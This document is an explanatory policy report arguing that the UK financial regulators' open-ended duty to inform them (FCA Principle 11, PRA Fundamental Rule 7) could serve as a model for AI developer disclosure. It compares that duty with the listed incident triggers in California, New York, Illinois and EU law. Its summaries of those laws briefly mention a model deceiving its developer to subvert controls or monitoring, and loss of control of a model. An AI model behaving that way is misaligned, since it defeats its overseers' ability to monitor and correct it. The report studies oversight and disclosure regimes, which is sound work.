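# Open-ended duties to inform regulators: UK financial rules as a model for AI developer disclosure

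## What an open-ended duty to inform a regulator is

An open-ended duty to inform a regulator is a legal obligation on a company to tell its regulator whatever the regulator would reasonably expect to know, not just events on a fixed list. Banks, insurers and investment firms in the United Kingdom have such a duty, in addition to many ordinary reporting rules. The duty addresses a gap in those rules. Officials write reporting forms in advance, based on what they already know about an industry, so the forms may not cover a new development that the company learns of first.

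This difficulty is acute with AI developers because much of their research happens internally, before any release. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a November 2026 post that because "most research happens within the frontier labs", outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how quickly progress is accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced the post. Current AI laws deal with this mainly through enumerated triggers, which are events or thresholds that a rule names in advance and that oblige a company to report when they occur. UK financial regulation has enumerated triggers too, but adds an open-ended duty.

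### The wording of the duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, has twelve short general rules called the Principles for Businesses. Principle 11, on relations with regulators, requires a firm to disclose appropriately to the FCA "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice" (FCA, *PRIN 2.1 The Principles*). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, has a rule that is the same in substance but requires disclosure to the PRA (Fundamental Rule 7 in the PRA's *Fundamental Rules*). *Regulatory notifications*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, treats the two as a single obligation that appears in two rulebooks.

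Earlier in the same sentence, both rules also require a firm to deal with its regulators "in an open and cooperative way". Lawyers would call the two obligations the limbs of the rule, and they have different functions.

The cooperation limb governs how a firm behaves once the regulator is in contact with it. For example, other PRA rules require a firm to let the PRA's representatives into its business premises during reasonable business hours, with or without notice, and to take reasonable steps to see that its agents and major outsourcing suppliers also deal openly with the PRA. The disclosure limb applies when the regulator has not asked anything. A bank could answer every question candidly and give full access to its premises, yet still break the rule by failing to disclose a matter the regulator did not know to ask about.

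In the PRA's version, the duties to cooperate and to disclose also differ in scope. A firm must cooperate with the PRA and with other regulators, in the UK or abroad, that have recognised jurisdiction over its regulated activities, but this rule requires it to disclose only to the PRA. The disclosure duty covers a wider range of activities, however. It extends to the firm's unregulated activities and takes into account what other companies in the same group are doing. The FCA gives Principle 11 a similar scope. This extension would matter if the rule were borrowed for another industry, because a duty that covered only regulated activities would miss whatever the legislature had not yet thought to regulate.

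A firm must disclose what the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, even if the firm itself considers the matter unimportant. The word "reasonably" keeps this from becoming a duty to report everything, but it also leaves a good deal of room for disagreement, often in hindsight, about what the firm should have disclosed. The FCA publishes fairly detailed guidance on applying the test, but the guidance is not exhaustive.

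### Two regulators, and two kinds of text

Principle 11 was originally a rule of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's main financial regulator until 2013. That year, the government's reforms after the financial crisis replaced the FSA with the FCA and the PRA. The PRA is part of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, and makes rules for the firms it regulates. The Bank's supervisors monitor whether firms meet its requirements, and separate enforcement staff investigate suspected breaches and can impose penalties. Large banks and insurers answer to both the PRA and the FCA, so they may have to report the same news to each.

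The PRA inherited a set of principles and then rewrote them as Fundamental Rules. The law firm RPC counted nine draft rules in *The Principle of Fundamental Rule*, its commentary on the PRA's proposals. Six reworked existing principles and three were new. RPC expected the PRA to rely on such broad rules to fill gaps left by specific ones. RPC was complaining about uncertainty, but filling those gaps is also the purpose of an open-ended duty. The final set, in force since June 2014, has eight rules and keeps the duty of disclosure intact.

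Reading either rulebook requires distinguishing rules from guidance. A rule binds firms, and a regulator can punish a breach of it. Guidance is the regulator's published explanation of a rule and does not itself bind anyone. The FCA marks each paragraph of its Handbook with an R for a rule or a G for guidance. Principle 11 is a rule, despite its generality. The FCA counts the Principles among its rules when it requires firms to report significant rule breaches, so a firm that fails to report something under Principle 11 may have to report that failure too.

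According to the FCA, the guidance beneath Principle 11 is meant to offer examples and "not to give comprehensive advice" on what a firm must notify. A compliance officer who finds that none of the examples fits must therefore still consider whether the principle requires notification. The FCA can update the examples as the industry changes without changing the principle. The current guidance includes monetary figures dated June 2026, though the principle itself has none.

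### Three ways a regulator learns things

Information reaches the FCA from firms through three channels, which the FCA describes at the start of its chapter on notifications.

The first is the regular return, a set form that a firm fills in on a set date, covering such matters as its finances or its transactions. Because every firm of a given type answers the same questions, supervisors (the staff who follow firms over time) can compare firms with one another and each firm with its own past. But a return covers only the subjects its designers chose.

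The second channel is notification of events listed in the rules. Unlike a return, a notification concerns a particular matter. A firm must tell the FCA immediately if, for example, someone petitions to wind it up, or if it learns that an employee may have committed a significant fraud against a customer. The timing depends on events, but the regulator has still decided which subjects firms must report.

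The third channel, the open-ended duty, is the only one in which the firm chooses the subject. The firm has to connect a fact that it alone knows with one of the regulator's concerns, which is harder than filling in a form. Failure is also harder to detect, because a supervisor can see that a return is missing but may have no sign that a firm has stayed silent about a new kind of problem.

The line between the second and third channels is less clear than this suggests. The FCA's list of things a firm must report immediately includes "any matter which could have a significant adverse impact on the firm's reputation", and applying that item takes nearly as much judgement as applying Principle 11. A legislature that prefers a list of triggers can still make some of them broad.

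The FCA can demand information from firms, appoint investigators and apply for a warrant to enter premises. But according to its *SUP 2.1 Application and purpose*, it prefers to get information through an open and cooperative relationship, and uses its statutory powers when that approach will not produce the necessary results. Part of the reason for a rule like Principle 11 must be that a power to demand answers is most useful when the regulator already suspects something. The criminal law has a similar gap. It is an offence to knowingly or recklessly give the FCA materially false or misleading information in purported compliance with a requirement. A firm that gives no information at all on a new matter does not commit that offence, but it can breach Principle 11.

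### A change that no form asked about

Two terms help explain how this bears on AI companies. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A company that wants AI to speed up its research has good reason to use its newest model, which is often unreleased. People outside mostly judge progress by testing models after release. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledged that public benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development itself. Showing that requires evidence from inside the companies.

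In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, based on a prototype measure called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, on this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" means AL4 on a scale that Anthropic took from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI collaborates, meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, a person sets the task in general terms and keeps watch, and the AI can do most of the work itself. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. The 26% is therefore the share of work that Claude led under human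 instruction and supervision, not the share it did alone.

The number is uncertain because Anthropic derived it from internal work records, including Slack messages, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders cannot rerun the exercise because the records are private. But a rating model that consistently favored Claude would inflate the figures for both months, so a steady bias cannot easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The direction of the change seems much more certain than its exact size.

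Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, but no later value of the index seems to have appeared by early November 2026. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) was still reporting the September figure on 17 October. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that number. Its estimate measures the rate of progress rather than a share of work, so it neither updates nor confirms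 the 26%.

The METR study also gives some idea of how much outsiders miss when they can't see unreleased models. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, one of its released models, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index and attributed the difference to including newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that someone looking only at public models could still make a case that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. He thought that case failed once the internal models were included.

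Even then the public saw only part of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked showing other developers how to go faster. These objections to publication have less force against a confidential message to a regulator, provided that the regulator can keep the information secret.

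Anthropic disclosed all of this voluntarily. It designed the index, chose when to publish it, and invited METR in. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) described the September measurements as a way to help communicate the pace of AI development, and no law required them. A UK bank whose central activity had changed as much in six months would have had to consider whether the FCA and the PRA would reasonably expect to be told. The specific triggers listed in AI laws do not require developers to consider the question in that form.

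One possible view is that an open-ended duty on AI developers would alert a government to unforeseen developments in AI research better than a fixed list of reportable events, because nobody can list such developments in advance and the developer's own staff see them first. Another is that it would do little or no better. On this second view, the UK duty works, to the extent that it does, because experienced supervisors, settled expectations and a record of penalties support it. Without them, a vague duty would leave developers to say nothing or report everything, and a well-drafted list would serve a government better.

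## What AI laws now require developers to report

Four laws set most of the reporting duties on companies that build the most capable AI models: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) and the European Union's AI Act. All four list the circumstances that trigger a duty to report. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

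### Who the laws cover

The three state laws share a template that California wrote first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report certain incidents, but only large ones must also send the state regular summaries about internal use. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one cannot be fined under the act for failing to report an incident.

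New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version let the state's attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The amendment lowered the caps to $1 million and $3 million.

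Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes its law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws. The Illinois details below follow the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that first passed the Senate. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), published after the signing, gives the same deadline and recipients for incident reports as that version does.

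Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing a "systemic risk". A company that provides one must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, about any serious incident. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act states the reporting duty in a sentence, and the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the steps. Companies can follow the Code or demonstrate compliance in some other way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

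In the table, "model weights" are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains a copy of them can run the model.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
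| Reportable event | Any of: unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | As California | As California | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU-law obligations protecting fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment |
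| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office within the Department of Financial Services; imminent risks as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general; imminent risks as California | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
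| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law; the state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Exempt from the public records law; the office may pass reports to other government bodies | Exempt from the public records law; onward sharing as California | Authorities must protect trade secrets and confidential information |
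| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | As New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European cap grows with a company's revenue, but California's is fixed. A large developer has revenues above $500 million a year, so California's cap comes to less than 0.2% of its annual revenue for each violation.

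### How narrow the triggers are

The state definition of an incident depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

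Most of the triggers therefore require that serious harm has already happened. If thieves copied a developer's most advanced model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident. California's legislators did consider a wider version, because the whistleblower chapter of SB 53 counts a theft of weights that causes property loss, but they left property out of the equivalent reporting trigger.

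Only the deception trigger can require a report before anyone is harmed. It applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke them, and the episode demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk. A developer that found an episode of deception alarming but thought the risk of catastrophe was unchanged would not have to report it.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also limited to foreseeable risks, so the parts of the law that depend on that definition do not apply to a risk that no one could have foreseen. This is an awkward restriction for a law meant to warn the government of surprises. The legislature's findings state a broader aim, which is for incident reporting to help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. But the emergence of a new capability does not by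 itself oblige a developer to report anything.

The European definition covers a wider range of harm. It includes indirect effects and infringements of fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of victims, and a single death is enough. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories to the Code must also report when a model "is reasonably suspected to have caused" a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline as two days for such a disruption and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The breach rule could cover a theft of model weights that the American laws would miss. But the European duty also begins with an incident, so a change in how a company does its research doesn't trigger it.

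Article 73 of the Act creates a separate European duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Much of the published advice on incident reporting concerns this duty. The European Commission (2025) noted in its draft guidance on Article 73 that the guidance does not cover the duty on general-purpose models.

### When the clock starts, and what the report contains

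California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but doesn't specify how sure they must be that one has occurred. New York's 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). The "or" leaves developers some room to argue that they may wait for their own determination. Illinois removed that argument by keeping only the reasonable-belief test.

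State reports can be very short. A California report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but don't have to. The Code requires far more detail from its signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must set out the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

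A developer could meet California's reporting requirement with a single paragraph. That may be enough for an emergency agency deciding whom to call, but it gives little information to anyone trying to understand a new kind of failure.

### Which duties reach internal deployment

The state incident duties apply to unreleased models because the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), like California's law, defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. If an unreleased model deceived its developer in the way the law describes, the developer would have to report the deception.

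The provision on internal use is more important here. In all three states, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services, while New York requires its office to agree to the change. California's office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

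These summaries work like the regular returns that UK firms send the FCA, but the company has much more control over the contents. It must summarise "any assessment", so if it has made none, it has nothing to summarise. The laws partly close this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. A developer can be fined for not following its framework, including for skipping assessments it promised to carry out. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides what the assessments examine and how often they take place.

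Internal deployment does not trigger the laws' other main disclosure, the transparency report that a developer publishes with a new model. The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company's whole research staff could therefore use a model for months before the company had to publish the report.

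Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 for companies that already qualify as large. The auditor may see unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes and other material reasonably necessary for the audit, which could give an outsider a rare look inside the company. But the audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency provisions, and the state receives a redacted copy of the result. The law does not require the auditor to report anything else of interest it finds.

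European law reaches internal deployment less directly. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of models before a company places them on the market, and the Code's main document, a safety and security report on each model, is due at the AI Office before the company does so. However, Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Since the test usually depends on computing power, the notification can arrive while a model is still in training. The Commission learns from it that a large model exists, but little about what the company is doing with it.

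### Whether any law asks about automated AI research

No state law mentions automated AI research. A developer would have to report on it only if it had assessed the practice as a source of catastrophic risk, which the laws define narrowly. If a company concluded that having AI models write and run its experiments made it more likely that a model would evade control and cause mass casualties, its next quarterly summary should include that conclusion. The summary could omit the subject if the company found that its models were doing most of its research and that progress had doubled in speed, but saw no link to weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. A rise like the one Anthropic measured in the share of its research done by Claude would therefore not be reportable in itself.

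The European Code comes closer. An appendix to its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the model capabilities that signatories should consider when identifying systemic risks, so a thorough safety report could discuss it. But a company could fully describe this capability without disclosing how much of its own research the model now performs or how much faster that research has become.

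### The search for a residual clause

None of the four laws contains an open-ended duty, or any wording with the same effect. Several provisions resemble such a duty in part.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the most likely basis for an open-ended duty. It allows the new office to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The Act's list of examples, which includes information about the aftermath of incidents, is expressly not exhaustive. The office could use this power to add reporting triggers without new legislation, and might try to write an open-ended duty into its regulations. It is uncertain whether a court would accept such a broad rule under a power to "consider" requirements. This section imposes no duties on developers until the office acts.

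New York also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement and to renew it whenever the reported information changes materially. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer would have to update it after moving its head office but not after handing its research to AI models. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the provision in full.

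Framework updates are another possibility. The state laws require a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that rewrote its framework because its research had accelerated would presumably have to give that as the reason. But this duty applies only when the company decides to change the framework. If research changes and the framework stays the same, the only safeguard is a yearly review, after which the developer updates the framework "as appropriate".

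The European duty requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Code's version goes well beyond one-off reports. A signatory must judge which information is relevant, much as a UK bank does, but only once an incident triggers the duty to report.

The Code's rule on updating safety reports seems to be the closest that any of these regimes comes to an open-ended duty. Signatories must revise a model's report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for regarding its risks as acceptable. The Code gives examples, but the test is not limited to them, so an unforeseen development could qualify. The duty is still narrower than Principle 11 in two ways. It attaches to a particular model on the market, whereas Principle 11 covers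 anything relating to the firm. It also depends on whether the company's own safety argument still holds, rather than on what the regulator would want to know.

The Commission can also demand documents and further information from providers under Article 91, and has been able to enforce these demands since 2 August 2026. This power has the same limit as the FCA's.

State agencies must report on a wider range of matters than developers. From 2028, New York's office must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders on "any developments relevant to the purposes" of the law, and Illinois's agency must do the same from 2029. California's Department of Technology must assess recent developments every year and recommend changes to the law's definitions. Developers have no matching duty to tell these agencies about such developments. Employees who speak up have some protection, but California's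 version covers only staff who handle the risk of critical incidents, and only when they reasonably believe they are disclosing a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

### Federal law and voluntary commitments

A White House executive order seeks to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. The order does not itself repeal any state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Officials in all three states may, and in Illinois must, designate federal reporting standards that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that meets those standards also satisfies the state's duty to report incidents, though in New York it must still send the state copies of its federal reports.

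A company that abandons a voluntary commitment may lose trust, but it does not break a reporting law. Such commitments include Anthropic's disclosures about its research and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

Safety frameworks blur this distinction. The big developers wrote their first frameworks voluntarily, according to the findings in SB 53, and the law now requires large developers to comply with whatever their frameworks contain. A developer that promised in its framework to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any major change in how it conducts AI research would probably be bound by that promise, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It could end that obligation by publishing a revised framework and its reasons for the change.

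## Deciding whether a matter must be reported

A compliance officer usually starts with the rules that name particular matters, then checks the regulators' examples of what the open-ended duty covers. If neither settles the question, the officer has to consider whether the regulator would reasonably expect to be told.

A mid-sized bank with 400,000 current-account customers finds a fault in the program that sends their standing orders each night. If the program stops partway and staff restart it, some payments go out twice. It has not stopped partway since the bank installed the current version four months ago, so no customer has lost money. The repair will take three weeks. The bank's engineers put the chance of a stoppage in that time at 1 in 1,000, and estimate that a restart would duplicate 500 payments averaging £40 each. The bank could refund the £20,000 the next day.

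### Matters that need immediate notice

The FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements* opens with four matters that a firm must report immediately:

- a failure to meet the threshold conditions, which are the minimum standards for keeping its authorisation
- anything that could significantly damage its reputation
- anything that could affect its ability to serve customers adequately and could seriously harm one of them
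- anything about the firm that could have serious financial consequences for the UK financial system or for other firms

Rule 2.1 of the PRA's Notifications Part names the same four.

The firm must report once it has information reasonably suggesting that one of these matters "has occurred, may have occurred or may occur in the foreseeable future", even if it is not certain. Because the rule covers matters that "may have occurred", the compliance officer has a reason to check how the bank knows that no payment has already gone out twice.

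For events that have not happened yet, the FCA tells firms to consider both how likely the event is and how severe the outcome would be. It gives no formula for combining the two and no probability above which a firm must report. It accepts that both may be hard to determine, but still expects firms to consider all the potential consequences properly.

When the PRA (2014) wrote its own rulebook, it proposed a rule with similar wording. Respondents objected that considering all the consequences of events was too much to ask. The PRA deleted the draft rule, but only because it thought rule 2.1 already required firms to do this, so their duty stayed the same.

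The bank's fault does not come close to any of the four matters. A stoppage is unlikely, and the harm would be small and easy to reverse.

Other rules require immediate notice of narrower events. The most relevant here covers rule breaches, because the fault may show that the bank failed to control its affairs effectively. The FCA tells firms to judge whether a breach is significant enough to report by considering the potential losses to the firm or its customers, how often the breach happened, what it implies about the firm's systems and controls, and any delay in finding or fixing it. Firms must report a breach of a requirement in the financial services statute itself, whatever its size. The bank found its fault before any loss and began repairs at once, so if there was a breach, it looks minor.

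### Examples of what the open-ended duty covers

The FCA's guidance on Principle 11 lists examples of what a firm should disclose. One group covers restructurings and expansions that could significantly affect a firm's risks or resources, such as opening a branch, launching a new type of product, giving up a regulated activity or outsourcing important work. Another covers significant failures in systems or controls, including any that the firm's auditor has pointed out. A third covers actions that would materially change the firm's capital or solvency, such as an unusually large dividend.

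Many reportable matters are plans rather than mishaps. A bank about to launch a profitable new product may have to tell the FCA even though nothing has gone wrong, because the launch could change the risks that supervisors need to watch. The incident triggers in the AI laws do not cover plans of this kind.

The FCA gives these events as examples, but rule 2.3 of the PRA's Notifications Part requires a firm to give notice of most of them. From 18 March 2027, the PRA will move outsourcing from rule 2.3 to a separate rule on material third-party arrangements. Fundamental Rule 7 applies alongside these rules to cover what they leave out.

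The duty also covers unregulated activities and the rest of the firm's group, which can affect the decision. The FCA includes the firm's appointed representatives, which carry on regulated business under the firm's responsibility without being authorised themselves. Suppose the bank's payments program came from a sister company that also uses it to run payrolls for other businesses. Even if running payrolls is unregulated, the bank couldn't ignore a risk of duplicated wages just because a sister company runs the payrolls. If the losses could drain money from the group, the bank's supervisors would have good reason to want to know.

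The example closest to the bank's case, on systems and controls, does not require anyone to have lost money. The bank must therefore look at why it missed the fault as well as what the fault could do. If testers overlooked one unusual sequence of events, the failure is probably not significant. If the bank stopped testing restarts across all its payment software two years ago, the failure is probably significant, and the bank should tell both regulators even though this fault could cost only £20,000.

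### The 2026 guidance on customer redress

Redress is compensation that a firm pays to customers it has treated badly. The FCA wanted to hear earlier about problems that could lead to large numbers of claims, so in July 2025 it proposed adding examples about redress to its guidance on Principle 11. The FCA's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), published in March, announced the final version, and the FCA's *Redress Reforms Instrument 2026* (2026) brought it into force on 1 June. Firms should now notify the FCA of circumstances that they consider:

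- may adversely affect at least 40% of the customers of a product or service
- may lead to total redress of at least £10 million, or at least half the firm's annual revenue from the product or service
- may lead to redress that would weaken the firm's capital or solvency
- have led, or may lead, to a comparatively high number of complaints
- may cause two or more consumers to lose more than £10,000 each

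Any one of these is enough. The 40% example has no minimum loss, so as worded it could cover a small overcharge that affects nearly half of a product's customers. The revenue test sets a lower threshold for small firms, so a firm that earns £200,000 a year from a product would meet it with £100,000 of redress.

In the consultation, many smaller firms worried that the thresholds were too high and could lead to underreporting. Consumer groups suggested mandatory reporting and a fixed deadline, such as five business days. The FCA kept the thresholds and set no fixed deadline. However, it changed the draft's 40% example to cover problems that "may" have a negative effect, rather than only those "likely to" have one, because it wanted to see emerging issues as early as possible.

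The FCA also told firms to use their judgement about reporting a problem that falls below a threshold but may be recurring or systemic, so the thresholds are not a safe harbour. A firm with £9 million of likely redress still has to consider whether the problem may be recurring or systemic.

The FCA maintains that its guidance clarifies existing obligations and creates no new ones. This is formally right, because Principle 11 already covered these problems. But the FCA will judge the reforms partly by whether firms notify it earlier, which suggests that at least some firms had been reading the principle more narrowly than the FCA did. Clarification also costs firms money, and the FCA estimated that reading the whole package of redress reforms and checking procedures against it would cost them £41.8 million, or £879 each on average.

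A legislature could copy this approach, in which the regulator adds numbers to a duty that already applies. A statute that listed only specific triggers would not have required anyone to report such problems until someone amended it.

### What the regulator would reasonably expect to know

If no listed matter or example fits, the bank must apply the general test. The test is objective, so the bank's honest view does not settle whether it must report. RPC's complaint that broad rules are uncertain is strongest here, because the compliance officer has to judge the matter from the regulator's point of view with no example to go by.

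The FCA says it needs notice of certain events so that it can monitor firms and react in good time. It also expects firms that bid in auctions covered by special regulations to report events "material to the FCA's supervision of that business". A firm can therefore apply the test by asking whether the news would change what a supervisor watches, asks or does. This rule of thumb is not the legal wording, but it fits the purpose of the duty.

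Suppose the bank bought its payments program from an outside supplier that also sells it to ten other banks. The loss at each bank would still be small, so the fault would probably not count as a matter with serious financial consequences for other firms, and it wouldn't reach any of the redress thresholds. But the bank's supervisors may not know about the fault, and they could use the information to warn the other ten banks. A reasonable regulator would probably expect the bank to report it. The bank can reach that answer without a rule on software faults, although separate rules on reporting operational incidents will apply from 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *Handbook Notice 139* (2026).

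The redress examples depend on the firm's own judgement, since they cover circumstances "that a firm considers" may cause harm, but they are not exhaustive. A firm that carelessly failed to consider an obvious risk might fall outside them and still breach the principle. The FCA says it could take action against a firm that failed to report an issue "when it is clear it should have done".

The word "reasonably" also limits what the regulator can expect. On redress, the FCA tells firms to decide on the evidence available at the time, after taking reasonable steps to get any more they need. If a risk looked remote after careful inquiry, the fact that it later materialised does not mean the firm should have reported it earlier, but a firm that made no inquiry is in a much weaker position.

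### Changing the probability and the loss

The table uses the same bank and fault throughout but varies the engineers' estimates. "Expected loss" is the chance of a stoppage multiplied by the total that would be sent out twice. The answers are judgements, since neither regulator publishes a scale.

| Chance of a stoppage before the repair | Customers affected | Total paid twice | Expected loss | Likely answer |
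|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 (0.1%) | £20,000 | £20 | No report |
| 1 in 2 | 6,000 (1.5%) | £240,000 | £120,000 | Borderline; a call to supervisors is sensible |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 (50%) | £120 million | £120,000 | Immediate report to both regulators |
| 1 in 10 million | 200,000 (50%) | £120 million | £12 | Probably no report, unless the fault reveals a significant control failure |

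The two middle cases have the same expected loss but different answers. If 200,000 people each lost £600 overnight, many could miss rent or mortgage payments, and the bank might have to find £120 million before it recovered any of the money. That could cause serious detriment to customers and damage the bank's reputation, so it needs immediate notice. A 1 in 1,000 chance is not too remote, because half the bank's current-account customers could suffer and the FCA deliberately chose "may" over "likely to" for problems on that scale. The duty therefore applies before harm is likely.

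The program has run for four months without stopping, but the case with even odds could arise if the bank plans to move it to new hardware next week and engineers expect the move to interrupt it. Each customer would lose about £40 for a day, which is not serious detriment, and the total is far below the redress thresholds. But the bank would be knowingly running an even chance of wrongly taking money from 6,000 people. Postponing the move would reduce the risk and mostly remove the reason to report. If the bank intends to go ahead, it should probably tell its supervisors first.

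The law firm Mills & Reeve describes firms in such cases as wary of raising alarms about matters that may turn out to be nothing, but aware that silence could bring sanctions. The bank in the first row can reasonably stay silent, though it would be wise to write down its reasons.

If the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 and only the loss rises, the point at which the redress examples begin to apply depends on the size of the payments. With payments averaging £40, the bank reaches the 40% threshold at 160,000 customers, when the total is only £6.4 million. With payments averaging £500, it reaches the £10 million threshold at 20,000 customers, or 5% of customers. Two customers could be enough if the fault duplicated payments of more than £10,000 and the bank could not get the money back for them.

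The effect of lowering the chance is less clear. At 1 in 10 million, the bank could fairly say that the event is not one that may occur in the foreseeable future. The cutoff for reporting a very severe event lies somewhere between that figure and 1 in 1,000, and reasonable compliance officers would put it in different places. They should also doubt the precision of such estimates, because engineers who have just discovered a fault that their testing missed may not know the odds to within a factor of ten.

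### Telling the regulator "appropriately"

Principle 11 and Fundamental Rule 7 require a firm to disclose matters "appropriately". Neither defines the word, but the regulators' other provisions show what it involves in practice.

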